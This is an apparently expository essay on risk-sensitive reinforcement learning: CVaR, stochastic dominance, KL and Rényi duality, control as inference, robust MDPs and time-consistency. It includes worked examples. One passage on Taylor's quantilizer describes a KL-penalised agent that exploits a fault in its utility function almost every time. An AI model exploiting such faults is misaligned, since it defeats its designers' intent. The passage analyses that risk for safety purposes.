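The agents without shaping still did fairly well, for two reasons. They chose each move by combining the probabilities of all the plans that began with it, rather than following the plan with the best score. And when they tried an unfamiliar plan, they learned where it led, and its score then got worse. So Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as an extra, hidden drive to explore, in addition to the novelty term that active inference includes for exploration.

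Exploring by accident is fine in a grid where the worst result is landing on the wrong square, but in an operating theatre it is close to the opposite of risk aversion. If ending at the goal earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a CVaR agent at α = 0.1 scores the unknown plan 0 and the known route 1.

### Penalising only the shortfall

A designer who likes having a target can keep it and drop the penalty for beating it. The economist Peter Fishburn proposed a measure of this kind in 1977. Choose a target return t, a single number, and define the below-target risk as

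E[ ((t − X)₊)ᵏ ],

where (t − X)₊ is the shortfall, as in the formula for CVaR, and the power k sets how much more a large shortfall counts than several small ones. With k = 1 this is the average shortfall below a fixed threshold. An agent that maximises its mean return minus some multiple of the below-target risk is maximising an expected utility, so it keeps the independence axiom, and it never objects to a higher return.

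*A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) brings the measure into reinforcement learning as a constraint on the agent. For k = 1, the shortfall of a sum is never larger than the sum of the shortfalls, provided the target for the sum equals the sum of the individual targets. An agent can therefore estimate an upper bound on the shortfall of a whole episode from the shortfalls of its parts.

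However, rewards given at each step do not necessarily measure the risk of the final result. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026), an agent learns from historical data to protect an option position, with a reward that penalises shortfalls at each step. The same hedge can rank differently by accumulated reward, by the variance of the final result and by its downside variance, which counts only shortfalls.

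Ávila Pires and colleagues instead applied a one-sided penalty to the whole return. Their agent maximised its expected return in a small grid world, with a heavy penalty if the return fell below a lower bound. For the eight bounds they report, from 3 down to −7, the average shortfall was at most 0.04. The average return was always above the bound, and when the bound was 3 it was higher by nearly 3 units, an excess that a matching objective would have penalised.

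A single number captures little of the shape of the results, so a designer may still want to specify a whole distribution. Stochastic dominance lets the designer do this without penalising high returns. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition of first-order dominance, under which X dominates Y if, for every threshold z, the probability of a return of at most z is no higher under X than under Y. X is then at least as good as Y for every agent whose utility never falls as the return rises.

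Second-order dominance is a weaker condition because it requires agreement only among agents whose utility is also concave, meaning they are risk-averse or risk-neutral. AMPL (2013), a maker of optimisation software, gives an equivalent condition in slides on portfolio choice. For every α, the average over the worst α fraction of cases, or CVaR, must be at least as high under X as under Y. This removes the need to choose a single level, such as 0.15 or 0.25.

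The target from the first table can now serve as a benchmark to beat:

| Policy | Below-target risk (t = 10, k = 2) | First-order dominance over the target | Second-order dominance over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 0 | No | Yes |
| 20 (0.9), 0 (0.1) | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 (0.9), −10 (0.1) | 40 | No | No |
| 20 for certain | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 for certain | 100 | No | No |

The sure 10 fails the first-order test only because the target reaches 20 a fifth of the time. The gamble with crashes fails both tests, and the sure 20 passes both. An agent that maximises mean return among the policies that pass will therefore pick the sure 20. The designer specified the same four probabilities as before, but the agent now makes a much better choice.

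Dominance is a demanding test, and in many pairs of distributions neither dominates the other. An agent in training usually needs a measure of how far it is from passing. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that compares the agent's returns with the benchmark's quantile by quantile, from worst to best. The gap at each quantile is a shortfall if the agent's return is lower and a surplus if it is higher. The total shortfall is zero when the agent dominates, and the total shortfall and surplus add up to the Wasserstein distance. A designer who was matching returns by that distance can therefore make the objective one-sided by dropping the surplus.

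Protection against bad outcomes depends on whether the objective constrains the surplus over the target or the shortfall below it. Chittepu and colleagues train language models to have less harmful outputs than a reference model, and their constraint, restated for gains, requires a minimum surplus. The gamble with crashes has a surplus of 8 over the target and a shortfall of 0.9, all of it in the worst tenth of cases, so it would satisfy any required surplus up to 8. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a large surplus does not by itself establish dominance. Limiting the shortfall would protect the tail directly.

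Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński developed the theory of optimising under stochastic dominance constraints. In ordinary constrained optimisation, each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how much the optimal value would change if the constraint were relaxed slightly. *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004) proves that the multiplier of a dominance constraint is a nondecreasing concave utility function. The designer who could not say whether a loss should count as 1001 or 1005 can therefore provide a benchmark distribution instead, and the solution will include a corresponding utility function. A companion paper, *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2004), expresses the second-order constraint through the averages of the worst cases. The multiplier then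 becomes a rank-dependent utility, of the kind that can accommodate the Allais choices.

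## When a divergence penalty is a risk measure

The KL divergence also appears in a tail-risk objective, where it has a different role. Take a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.9, for a mean of 9. Its entropic risk is the sure return that an agent with exponential utility finds equally good. At a risk aversion of θ = 0.5, this is 4.49. The same value results if an imaginary adversary chooses new probabilities to minimize the agent's expected return plus a penalty set by the KL divergence between the new and original probabilities.

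### An adversary who pays

Write p for the model's probabilities and q for the adversary's. The adversary wants the lowest possible value of

E_q[X] + KL(q‖p)/θ,

which is the agent's mean return under q plus the payment. A larger θ makes changes cheaper. Moving the return inside the logarithm, as in the derivation of fully probabilistic design, gives

Σ q(x) [ x + (1/θ) ln( q(x)/p(x) ) ] = (1/θ) Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / (p(x) e^(−θx)) ).

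Let Z = E_p[e^(−θX)] and q*(x) = p(x) e^(−θx)/Z. The right-hand side is then KL(q‖q*)/θ − (1/θ) ln Z. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals q*. What remains is the entropic risk:

min over q of { E_q[X] + KL(q‖p)/θ } = −(1/θ) ln E_p[e^(−θX)].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) calls this the Donsker–Varadhan formula. In the example, the best adversary raises the probability of getting 0 from 0.1 to 0.943. The mean drops to 0.57 and the divergence is 1.96, so the penalty is 1.96/0.5 = 3.92, and the mean plus the penalty is 4.49.

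CVaR has an adversary who pays nothing but works under a cap:

CVaR_α(X) = min of E_q[X] over all q with q(x) ≤ p(x)/α for every x.

The adversary minimizes the mean by raising the probabilities of the worst results to the cap until the total reaches one. This puts all the probability on the worst α fraction of cases, so the mean under q is CVaR. At α = 0.2, the cap is five times the original probability. The chance of getting 0 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the mean under q is 5.

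This form shows that CVaR also guards against some errors in the model. If the real failure rate is up to five times the modelled one, the mean return is still at least 5. The guarantee doesn't cover outcomes the model leaves out, because five times zero is zero. The adversary with a divergence penalty has the same limit, since the divergence is infinite for any q that includes such an outcome.

Grand-Clément also describes the entropic value at risk, in which the adversary has a fixed KL budget of ln(1/α). At α = 0.2 the budget is 1.61, which lets the adversary raise the failure probability to about 0.865 and reduces the gamble's value to 1.35. This measure is never higher than CVaR at the same α, because any q that satisfies CVaR's cap has ln(q/p) of at most ln(1/α) everywhere and is therefore within the KL budget. With a fixed budget, doubling every return doubles the value. Entropic risk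 lacks this property because the penalty for changing the probabilities stays the same when the returns double.

### When the agent moves the probabilities

Now let the agent choose q, and let it pay for leaving p. The same algebra with the signs reversed gives

max over q of { E_q[X] − KL(q‖p)/θ } = (1/θ) ln E_p[e^(θX)].

For the gamble, this value is 9.79, which is more than the mean. The agent lowers the failure probability to under 0.1 percent and incurs a penalty of 0.20. *Particle Value Functions* (Maddison, Lawson and colleagues, 2017) treats the cautious and optimistic values as one family with a single parameter. As the parameter increases, the value rises from the lowest possible return, through the mean, to the highest.

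An agent under a cap gets the mean of the best α fraction of cases. For this gamble, that mean is 10 when α = 0.2.

| Who chooses the probabilities | Pays KL/θ, θ = 0.5 | Capped at p/α, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 4.49 | 5 |
| Nobody | 9 | 9 |
| Agent | 9.79 | 10 |

Optimism is a mistake only if the agent can't set the probabilities. An agent does control the probabilities of its own actions, and Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed capping them to make AI safer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a default distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the highest-ranked ones that together make up, say, 10 percent of the default probability.

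No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was by default, so the expected harm from any side effect is at most ten times the default level, even if the utility function omits that harm. Taylor shows that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

A KL penalty gives no such guarantee. Suppose the default policy exploits a fault in the utility function once in a million actions, scoring 100, and scores 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes expected utility minus 5 units per nat of divergence from that policy multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^20, or about 485 million, and uses it 99.8 percent of the time. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent of the default policy's actions uses it once in ten thousand decisions.

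The guarantee weakens when the agent decides repeatedly. If each decision can make an action at most ten times as likely as by default, ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Inference that assumes good luck

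Some reinforcement learning algorithms treat the environment's probabilities as though the agent could choose them. They come from "control as inference", which turns planning into a question about conditional probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, meaning "this step was optimal", whose probability of a yes is exp(reward). (Subtracting a constant from the rewards keeps this below one.) The algorithm assumes a yes at every step and infers which actions the agent probably took. The probability of a path, given all those yeses, is proportional to

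P(path) × exp(total reward).

If actions have certain results, this is harmless: better paths are simply more probable. If results are random, the inferred value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp(V(s′))],

where V(s′) is the inferred value of the next state. The second term is the optimistic value from the table, at θ = 1. Levine warns that a single very good outcome can dominate this average even when other likely outcomes are terrible.

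The effect is large for the on-time delivery robot, which can earn a certain reward of 8 or take the shortcut for an even chance of 10 or 0. Under exact inference, the shortcut has a value of ln(0.5e^10 + 0.5) = 9.31, and the robot takes it 79 percent of the time. Exact inference conditions on everything having gone well, in which case the parcel almost certainly arrived by noon. The inferred chance of losing it is therefore about 1 in 22,000, although the real chance is one half.

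Nuijten and colleagues trace the error to conditioning on success, which favours paths where chance events turn out well for the agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same error as the agent implicitly assuming that it can influence the dynamics. KL control makes this assumption explicitly.

The standard correction is to keep the real transition probabilities and find the policy whose paths are closest, in KL divergence, to the inferred ones. The shortcut is then worth its ordinary mean of 5, and the robot takes it only 5 percent of the time. Levine's variational version of control as inference is therefore risk-neutral about the environment.

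Optimism can still help during training. Maddison and colleagues point out that a reward may be rare only because the current policy seldom reaches it. They trained agents in Cliffworld, a small grid with a cliff, using an approximation to the risk-sensitive value. No run that optimized the ordinary mean solved the task, even with 64 agents, while more risk-seeking agents explored more widely and eventually solved it. In a deterministic environment, an agent that finds a good path by chance can repeat it exactly, so there's little danger of mistaking a lucky outcome for a good policy.

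### Caution from a different divergence

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, also keep the real transition probabilities, but replace the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 1 + η is

D(q‖p) = (1/η) ln E_q[ (q/p)^η ].

The KL divergence is the plain average of ln(q/p). The Rényi divergence is an exponential average of the same quantity. When η is positive, it gives extra weight to paths that are far more likely under the agent than under the target. If the target comes from the reward, those are mostly the paths with low returns.

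With the reward-built target above, minimising this divergence means maximising

−(1/η) ln E[ exp( −η (R − Σ ln π(a | s)) ) ],

where R is the total reward and the sum runs over the actions taken. This is the entropic risk of the return plus a bonus for unpredictable actions, with η in the place of θ. Positive η makes the agent risk-averse and negative η makes it risk-seeking. As η approaches zero, the objective becomes the risk-neutral one, and as η approaches −1, the policy becomes the one from exact inference. The on-time robot passes through all of these:

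| η | Value of the shortcut | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (exact inference) | 9.31 | 79% |
| −0.5 | 8.63 | 65% |
| 0 (KL divergence) | 5 | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.07% |

A target-matching objective can therefore be risk-averse about the reward, provided that its divergence gives extra weight to bad surprises. CVaR's cap on the ratio q/p belongs to the same family. As η grows without limit, the Rényi divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio q/p, so CVaR's adversary can choose only a distribution q whose Rényi divergence of infinite order from p is at most ln(1/α).

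Ito and Kashima tested a learning algorithm based on this idea on a simulated pendulum. They trained policies with different values of η on a pendulum of length 1, then lengthened it to 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. The policies performed about equally well during training, but those with larger η lost less performance on the longer pendulums. Only the policy with η = 0.02 kept nearly the same distribution of costs. The risk-neutral policy had a second cluster of episodes with very high costs at length 1.5.

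That looks like the protection against a wrong model that the adversary is meant to provide, but the evidence is weak. Ito and Kashima selected only one policy for each η. The standard simulated pendulum is also deterministic, and by their theorem the best policy for a deterministic system is the same for every η. The differences must therefore come from the learning process or from the limited policies the network could represent. Learning was also numerically unstable and failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03.

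### Training against a learned adversary

Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, turn the Donsker–Varadhan formula into a training method called rsVAC. It first learns a model of the environment, including random rewards, from experience, and then alternates between two steps.

1. Change the learned model in the agent's favour or against it, paying the KL divergence from the original.
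2. Improve the policy inside the changed model, with the payment included in the reward.

The sign of the parameter β determines whether the agent is risk-averse or risk-seeking, and its magnitude determines how heavily changes to the model are penalised. A risk-averse agent has a negative β, with risk aversion θ = 1/|β|, and trains in a model where things go wrong more often than they really do. A risk-seeking agent has a positive β and trains in a model where things go well more often than they really do. When |β| is large, the penalty is so strong that the model barely changes.

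This avoids the unstable exponentials that Granados and colleagues attribute to more direct methods. But entropic risk is the minimum over all adversaries, and the adversary here is a neural network that can only approximate that minimum. A weak adversary therefore makes a policy look safer than it is. For a risk-seeking agent, the error instead understates the optimistic value.

Their introductory example has three actions. The first gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability, the second gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the third always gives 1. A risk-neutral agent takes the first, which has a mean of 2, while a strongly risk-seeking agent takes the second. A risk-averse agent takes the third once θ exceeds about 0.61.

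The trained agents behaved in the same way. In a grid with a cliff, the risk-seeking agent (β = 1) took the shortest path to the goal and sometimes fell, while the risk-averse one (β = −0.5) took longer paths and avoided the cliff altogether. In another test, the agent had to leave a square through the bottom edge. The reward grew towards the corners, but leaving through a side brought a penalty of 100. The agents aimed close to the sides with β = 2, stayed near the middle with β = −2, and mostly ended up in between with β = 100.

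The hardest tests used three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: an inverted pendulum, a running "cheetah" and a swimmer. Granados and colleagues added noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 to the reward in part of each environment. Over ten runs, rsVAC learned to avoid the noisy parts and earned higher average returns than three other risk-averse methods. One of these, mean-variance policy iteration, also avoided the noise.

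Zero-mean noise tests whether an agent avoids variability, but it is a weak test of whether the agent avoids rare disasters. Those occur only in the two simpler tests, when the agent falls from the cliff or exits through the side.

### Robust planning

In a robust MDP, the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly, and an adversary picks the worst ones from a permitted set. In a "soft" robust MDP, the adversary can pick any probabilities but is penalized for deviating from the designer's model. Both resemble the games above, but an episode has many steps, and whether the match is exact depends on how the adversary's limit is divided among those steps.

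| Objective for a fixed policy, without discounting | Limit on the matching adversary |
|---|---|
| Entropic risk of the whole return | Pays KL/θ at every step |
| CVaR of the whole return | Can multiply the probability of any path by at most 1/α |
| CVaR applied afresh at every step | Can multiply each transition probability by at most 1/α |

For entropic risk, the match is exact because the KL divergence between two distributions over paths is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. The adversary can therefore incur its penalty step by step, and earlier penalties have no effect on what it can do next.

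For CVaR of the whole return, the limit applies to the episode as a whole. At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply the probability of a trajectory by at most 5. It can therefore double the probability of a bad transition at two steps, for a factor of 4, but not at three, for a factor of 8, so its options at each step depend on its earlier choices. This objective also corresponds exactly to a robust problem, and *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Chow and colleagues with establishing the connection. But the problem isn't an ordinary robust MDP, where the permitted probabilities at one state don't depend on choices elsewhere. Grand-Clément notes that limits linking different states and steps typically make the optimisation hard.

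Applying CVaR separately at every step makes the problem exactly equivalent to an ordinary robust MDP again, but it also changes the objective. The adversary gets a new allowance at each step, so the result generally differs from the CVaR of the whole return.

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) proves a general equivalence between soft robust and risk-sensitive problems with discounting. It holds for any convex risk measure applied at each step, a class that includes entropic risk and every coherent measure. Each such measure has a matching penalty, which for entropic risk is the KL divergence. With that penalty, every fixed policy has the same value in both problems, and the optimal values are also equal.

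The theorem of Zhang and colleagues depends on how the objective treats an agent that randomises. In older formulations, randomness in the agent's choice of actions counted as risk, and the adversary's permitted set changed with the policy. Zhang and colleagues apply the risk measure only to the environment's randomness and take a plain average over the agent's actions. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) establishes a related link to robust MDPs for problems with continuous states and unbounded costs.

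### Forecasts, defaults and wishes

In the adversary's game, p is a forecast of what will happen, while in the agent's game it is a default, meaning what happens if the agent makes no effort. A target distribution describes what the designer wants, so it is neither a forecast nor a default.

If the target is the gamble itself, an agent that always gets 10 has a divergence of 0.105 and ranks below an agent that matches the gamble exactly. No adversary produces that ranking, because under both entropic risk and CVaR a sure 10 is worth 10 and the gamble is worth at most 10. Even the optimistic agent values the gamble at 9.79.

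If every return goes up, the mean goes up under every q, so the minimum and maximum over q go up too. Every value in this family is therefore monotone, whereas a target-matching objective can penalise an improvement.

There is one important exception. If the designer builds the target from a default p₀ and a return X, with probabilities proportional to p₀ exp(X/λ), then

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p₀) − E_q[X]/λ + a constant.

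Minimising this is the agent's game with θ = 1/λ. The agent is optimistic if it treats the environment's probabilities as its own to change, and risk-neutral about the environment if it keeps them fixed. It becomes cautious only with a change such as Ito and Kashima's.

For a target that the designer draws by hand, duality still produces an adversary, but one who chooses the rewards:

−KL(q‖p) = min over functions g of { E_q[g(X)] + ln E_p[e^(−g(X))] }.

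This adversary responds to the agent that always gets 10 by setting the reward for 10 to zero and making the reward for 0 very large. The first term is then zero and the second approaches ln 0.9, which again gives the penalty of 0.105. The adversary hurts the agent by making the worse result the more valuable one, whereas CVaR's adversary can make bad results more likely but can't change which results are bad.

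## Planning over many steps

The delivery robot found its best policy by working backwards from the halfway point. This works if the best action there is also best for the whole trip, which is always true for the mean but may not be for CVaR or a target distribution. With those objectives, an agent that reconsiders its plan halfway may choose a different action from the one it planned at the depot.

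### Plans that come apart

Suppose an agent receives 20 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. The agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.5.

| Choice on tails | CVaR before the flip | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble on 0 or 10 | 5 | 0 |

Before the flip, the worst half of cases is the tails half. Every case in that half counts equally, so the agent compares the gamble's mean of 5 with the sure 4 and plans to gamble. After tails, the agent applies CVaR to the remaining cases. The worst half is now the losing half of the gamble, so the agent takes the 4. The same α now covers a quarter of the original cases instead of half.

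Target matching has the same problem. Suppose a museum wants half its visitors to see the east wing and half to see the west wing. Half of them arrive with tickets for the east wing only, and a guide robot chooses for the rest. If the robot sends all the rest west, the split is fifty-fifty and the KL divergence is zero. But a robot that applies the fifty-fifty target each time it makes a choice will send half of the rest east. Three quarters of all visitors then see the east wing, and the divergence is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.131.

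Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if the original plan is still optimal for the remaining steps when the problem is solved again after some of the chance events. Neither of these problems is time-consistent, and both agents do worse by their original objectives. The first has a CVaR of 4 when it could have had 5, and the second has a divergence of 0.131 when it could have had zero.

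Ordering the agent to stick to its first plan would keep it from changing course later, but the designer still has to find that plan. Working backward, the designer evaluates the tails state before the coin flip, compares 4 with 0 there, and rejects the gamble, even though it is part of the best plan.

### Why a penalty on whole paths is different

Fully probabilistic design, which penalises the divergence between whole paths, did work backwards without any trouble. The reason is the chain rule for KL divergence. Split a path into the part x that has already happened and the part y still to come. Then

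The KL divergence from q to p over x and y together equals the divergence between their marginals over x plus the divergence between their conditionals over y given x, averaged under q(x): KL( q(x, y) ‖ p(x, y) ) = KL( q(x) ‖ p(x) ) + Σ q(x) KL( q(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) ).

Once a particular x has happened, the agent can no longer affect the first term or the parts of the sum that belong to other histories. It can affect only the divergence between its future and the target's future, given x. The original plan already minimised that divergence for that history, so planning again changes nothing.

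A divergence on the final outcome alone doesn't split in this way, because the probability of an outcome is a sum over histories, q(y) = Σ q(x) q(y | x), and the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. For example, the best wing for a visitor without a ticket depends on where the ticket holders go, which the robot cannot determine from the current visitor alone. A target over returns has the same problem, since many histories can have the same return.

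Path targets avoid this inconsistency because the designer has to specify in advance what should happen in each branch. For the museum, a path target might give probability 0.5 to "ticket, east", 0.5 to "no ticket, west" and zero to "no ticket, east". The robot then sends visitors without tickets west, no matter when it is asked. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would make the robot just as consistent, but it would send three quarters of all visitors east. The designer therefore has to do the balancing between branches that an outcome target leaves to the planner.

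### What a backward pass can solve

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which objectives a backward calculation can optimise exactly. They assumed a fixed number of steps, no discounting, and actions that depend only on the current state and step. They let the algorithm store the whole distribution of future returns for every state, instead of a single number. At each state, the algorithm keeps the distribution with the best score and passes it back to the previous step.

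Even so, among continuous objectives, the algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy only for the mean, exponential utilities, and scores that rank policies in the same order as one of these. An objective is continuous here if a small change in the return distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance, changes the score only slightly.

The proof rests on two properties, each corresponding to information the algorithm lacks when it makes a choice. At the tails state, it has no information about what happens on heads, so mixing two distributions with the same third one must not reverse a preference between them. This is the independence axiom. The algorithm also has no information about how much reward the agent has already collected, so adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a preference either. Marthe and colleagues call this the translation property.

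The coin example shows that CVaR violates independence. CVaR ranks the sure 4 above the gamble when the two are compared alone, but below it once both are mixed with an even chance of 20. The museum robot's outcome target violates independence in the same way. The square-root utility satisfies independence but violates translation, because the agent preferred a sure 4 to a gamble on 0 or 14 but preferred the gamble when it already had 100.

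Together the two properties leave almost nothing. Independence and continuity imply an expected utility, with some function u. By translation, u(x + c) must rank gambles exactly as u(x) does, and two utilities with the same ranking differ only in their zero and unit. So

u(x + c) = A(c) u(x) + B(c).

If u is smooth, differentiating gives u′(x + c) = A(c) u′(x), so increasing x by c multiplies the slope by the same factor for every x. Only constant or exponential slopes have this property.

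Value at risk isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it fails independence and is therefore out as well.

Storing whole distributions does not help the algorithm in the coin example. It has complete information about both the sure 4 and the gamble, but it must discard one of them too early. When the policy is fixed, there is nothing to discard, and distributions become useful. Marthe and colleagues prove that if the program summarises each distribution by N quantiles, its error in a policy's CVaR grows at most with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in inverse proportion to N. In their test on a chain of 70 steps with 1,000 quantiles, the error did grow quadratically.

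Discounting removes even the exponential utility from the list. Later rewards shrink, so an agent with risk aversion θ at the start should evaluate the undiscounted rewards of a gamble t steps later with an aversion of only θγᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz reproduce an example from the 1970s in which the agent chooses between two gambles in every round, with γ = 0.25. The first gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. With θ = 1, the first gamble is worth 0.67 and the second 1.10 in the first round, so the agent takes the second, which is safer. In the second round its risk aversion has fallen to 0.25 and the values are 1.52 and 1.26, so the agent should take the riskier gamble from then on. An agent that started afresh with θ = 1 each round would always take the safer gamble. To avoid this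 mistake here, the agent only needs to keep track of which round it is in.

### Keeping track of the reward so far

CVaR needs more than a clock. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott found a repair in 2011, starting from the formula that writes CVaR as the best value of a threshold b minus the average shortfall below b, divided by α. For a fixed b, minimising the shortfall is an ordinary expected utility problem. It satisfies independence and fails only translation, and translation stops mattering if the agent knows what it has already collected. The algorithm is:

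1. Add the reward collected so far to the state.
2. Fix a threshold b.
3. Work backwards from the end. The final cost is the shortfall of the total below b, and in each augmented state the agent takes the action with the smallest expected cost.
4. Calculate b minus the expected shortfall divided by α. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the best.

For the coin, the search looks like this:

| Threshold b | Best choice on tails | Score |
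|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sure 4 | 4 |
| 6 | Sure 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Either | 4 |
| 9 | Gamble | 4.5 |
| 10 to 20 | Gamble | 5 |
| 22 | Gamble | 3 |

The best score is 5, as it should be. The agent also keeps to its plan, because after tails it compares average shortfalls below b = 10 and never applies CVaR a second time. The sure 4 leaves a shortfall of 6 and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 5, so the agent still gambles.

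The score is flat between 4 and 8, so a hill-climbing search that starts at b = 4 might stop there. The planner therefore has to try thresholds across the whole range. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a grid, and say that how wide it must be depends on the problem. In principle, the planner needn't repeat the backward pass for each threshold. Only the gap between b and the running total matters, so solving for every gap solves for every threshold.

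The main drawback is that the state gains an extra dimension, which is continuous and may have no obvious bounds. Marthe and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as needing much more computation in practice.

CVaR gives no weight to good results, which also does more harm over many steps. With b = 10, an agent that has just won 20 on heads has no reason to pick up another 5. Using the mean as a tie-breaker can therefore matter a good deal. Mirzanejad and colleagues quote results from Marc Rigter and colleagues for a ten-round betting game with α = 0.2, where lower costs are better. One CVaR planner had a mean cost of 82.86 and a tail cost of 91.84. A version that also improved the mean, without worsening the tail, reduced these to 75.33 and 91.79.

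### Keeping track of the risk level

Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a different addition to the state in 2015. They started from CVaR's adversary, who has a single allowance of 1/α to spend over the whole episode. If the current level is y and the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to s′ by ξ(s′), the level in s′ becomes yξ(s′):

CVaR_y(s) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) CVaR_yξ(s′)(s′),

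where ξ is at most 1/y and averages to one, and there is no reward for the step itself.

In the coin example with α = 0.5, the adversary doubles the probability of tails, which uses up the whole allowance. The level after tails is therefore 1, where CVaR equals the mean, so the agent gambles. The inconsistent agent's mistake was to keep using 0.5 after tails. The level also always lies between 0 and 1, so a planner can put it on a small grid, whereas a running total may be unbounded. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, list a series of later methods that built on the idea.

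The formula is exact for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level. Chow and colleagues extended it by letting the planner choose the best action separately for every combination of state and risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives examples in which the resulting policy is not the best one.

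A variant of the coin example shows how the decomposition goes wrong. Heads gives a reward of 6, while tails lets the agent choose between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 20. At α = 0.5, taking the 4 has a CVaR of 4. Gambling has a CVaR of 3, because the worst half of cases contains equal numbers of 0s and 6s. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 4, but the decomposition gives 4.75.

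To get the value down to 4, the adversary would have to put all the weight on tails, which makes the level there 1. But in the calculation, an agent at level 1 maximises its mean, so it switches to the gamble, which is worth 10. The adversary's best choice is a level of 0.625, where the agent is indifferent between its two actions and the value is 0.375 × 6 + 0.625 × 4 = 4.75. The calculation therefore lets the agent see how much weight the adversary has put on tails before it acts. When the agent runs, there is no such adversary, and the agent takes a single action on tails, which has to be judged under the worst weighting for that action.

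In this variant the planner reports too high a value and may pick the wrong action at the tie. In Hau and colleagues' example, which has three actions, it does pick the wrong one. Godbout and Durand worked through that example at α = 0.5. The planner takes the action that is best for α below 0.375, but a different action is best from 0.375 to 0.6875.

Godbout and Durand prove that the decomposition's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR. They also state that the two are equal exactly when every history can be assigned a risk level so that the levels follow from the true worst case, average out correctly at each step, and lead the policy to take the actions it did take. In the three-action example, no such assignment exists, because the true worst case requires a level of 1 in the decisive state and the policy takes the action in question only at levels up to 0.5.

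Part of the appeal was that one policy, given the right starting level, would be optimal for every α at once. Godbout and Durand show that no algorithm using the same augmented state can achieve this in general, at least for policies that don't randomise. In the same example, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all bring the agent to the same state at the same level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the level can take just one of those actions, so it can't be optimal for all three values of α.

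They advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest, and say that tracking the reward also requires this. The advice is sound for the risk-level method, but tracking the reward needs only one policy. A policy that minimises the expected shortfall for every gap between the threshold and the running total works for all values of α, because changing α only changes the agent's starting threshold.

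### Applying the risk measure at every step

A designer can avoid all this by changing the objective. Nested risk applies the measure afresh at each step to the value of what follows:

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ CVaR_α( V(s′) ) }.

Nested CVaR uses a Bellman equation with CVaR in place of the average. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give conditions under which this equation has a unique solution and a fixed policy on the original states is optimal. Their result covers a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and entropic risk. The plan is time-consistent by construction. They also report that nested CVaR is very popular in applications.

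Nested CVaR is harder to interpret than static CVaR. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average over the worst half of episodes, while nested CVaR takes the worst half again at every step. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin ten times and gets 1 for each head. The average over the worst half of episodes is about 3.8. The nested score is zero, which corresponds to ten tails in a row, a result that occurs on average once in 1,024 episodes. A hospital manager who chose α = 0.5 for nested CVaR to be moderately careful would get a planner that prepares for the worst case.

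The nested score also depends on when the agent learns the outcome of each random event. In the first coin example, the plan to gamble has a nested score of 0, because the gamble is worth 0 after tails and the worst half of the two values, 20 and 0, is 0. If the coin and the gamble were drawn at the same moment, the score would be 5, even though the returns would have the same distribution. A designer who models the same process in minutes instead of hours may therefore get a more cautious agent without changing α.

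When there is no discounting, the static and nested problems are equivalent for entropic risk but not for CVaR, as the coin example shows. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's remark that the two problems are equivalent without discounting is therefore too general.

Still, nested risk is a reasonable choice when somebody will judge the agent anew at each stage, as regulators do with a bank that must calculate its expected shortfall every day. Consistency from day to day may then matter more than a simple statement about the total.

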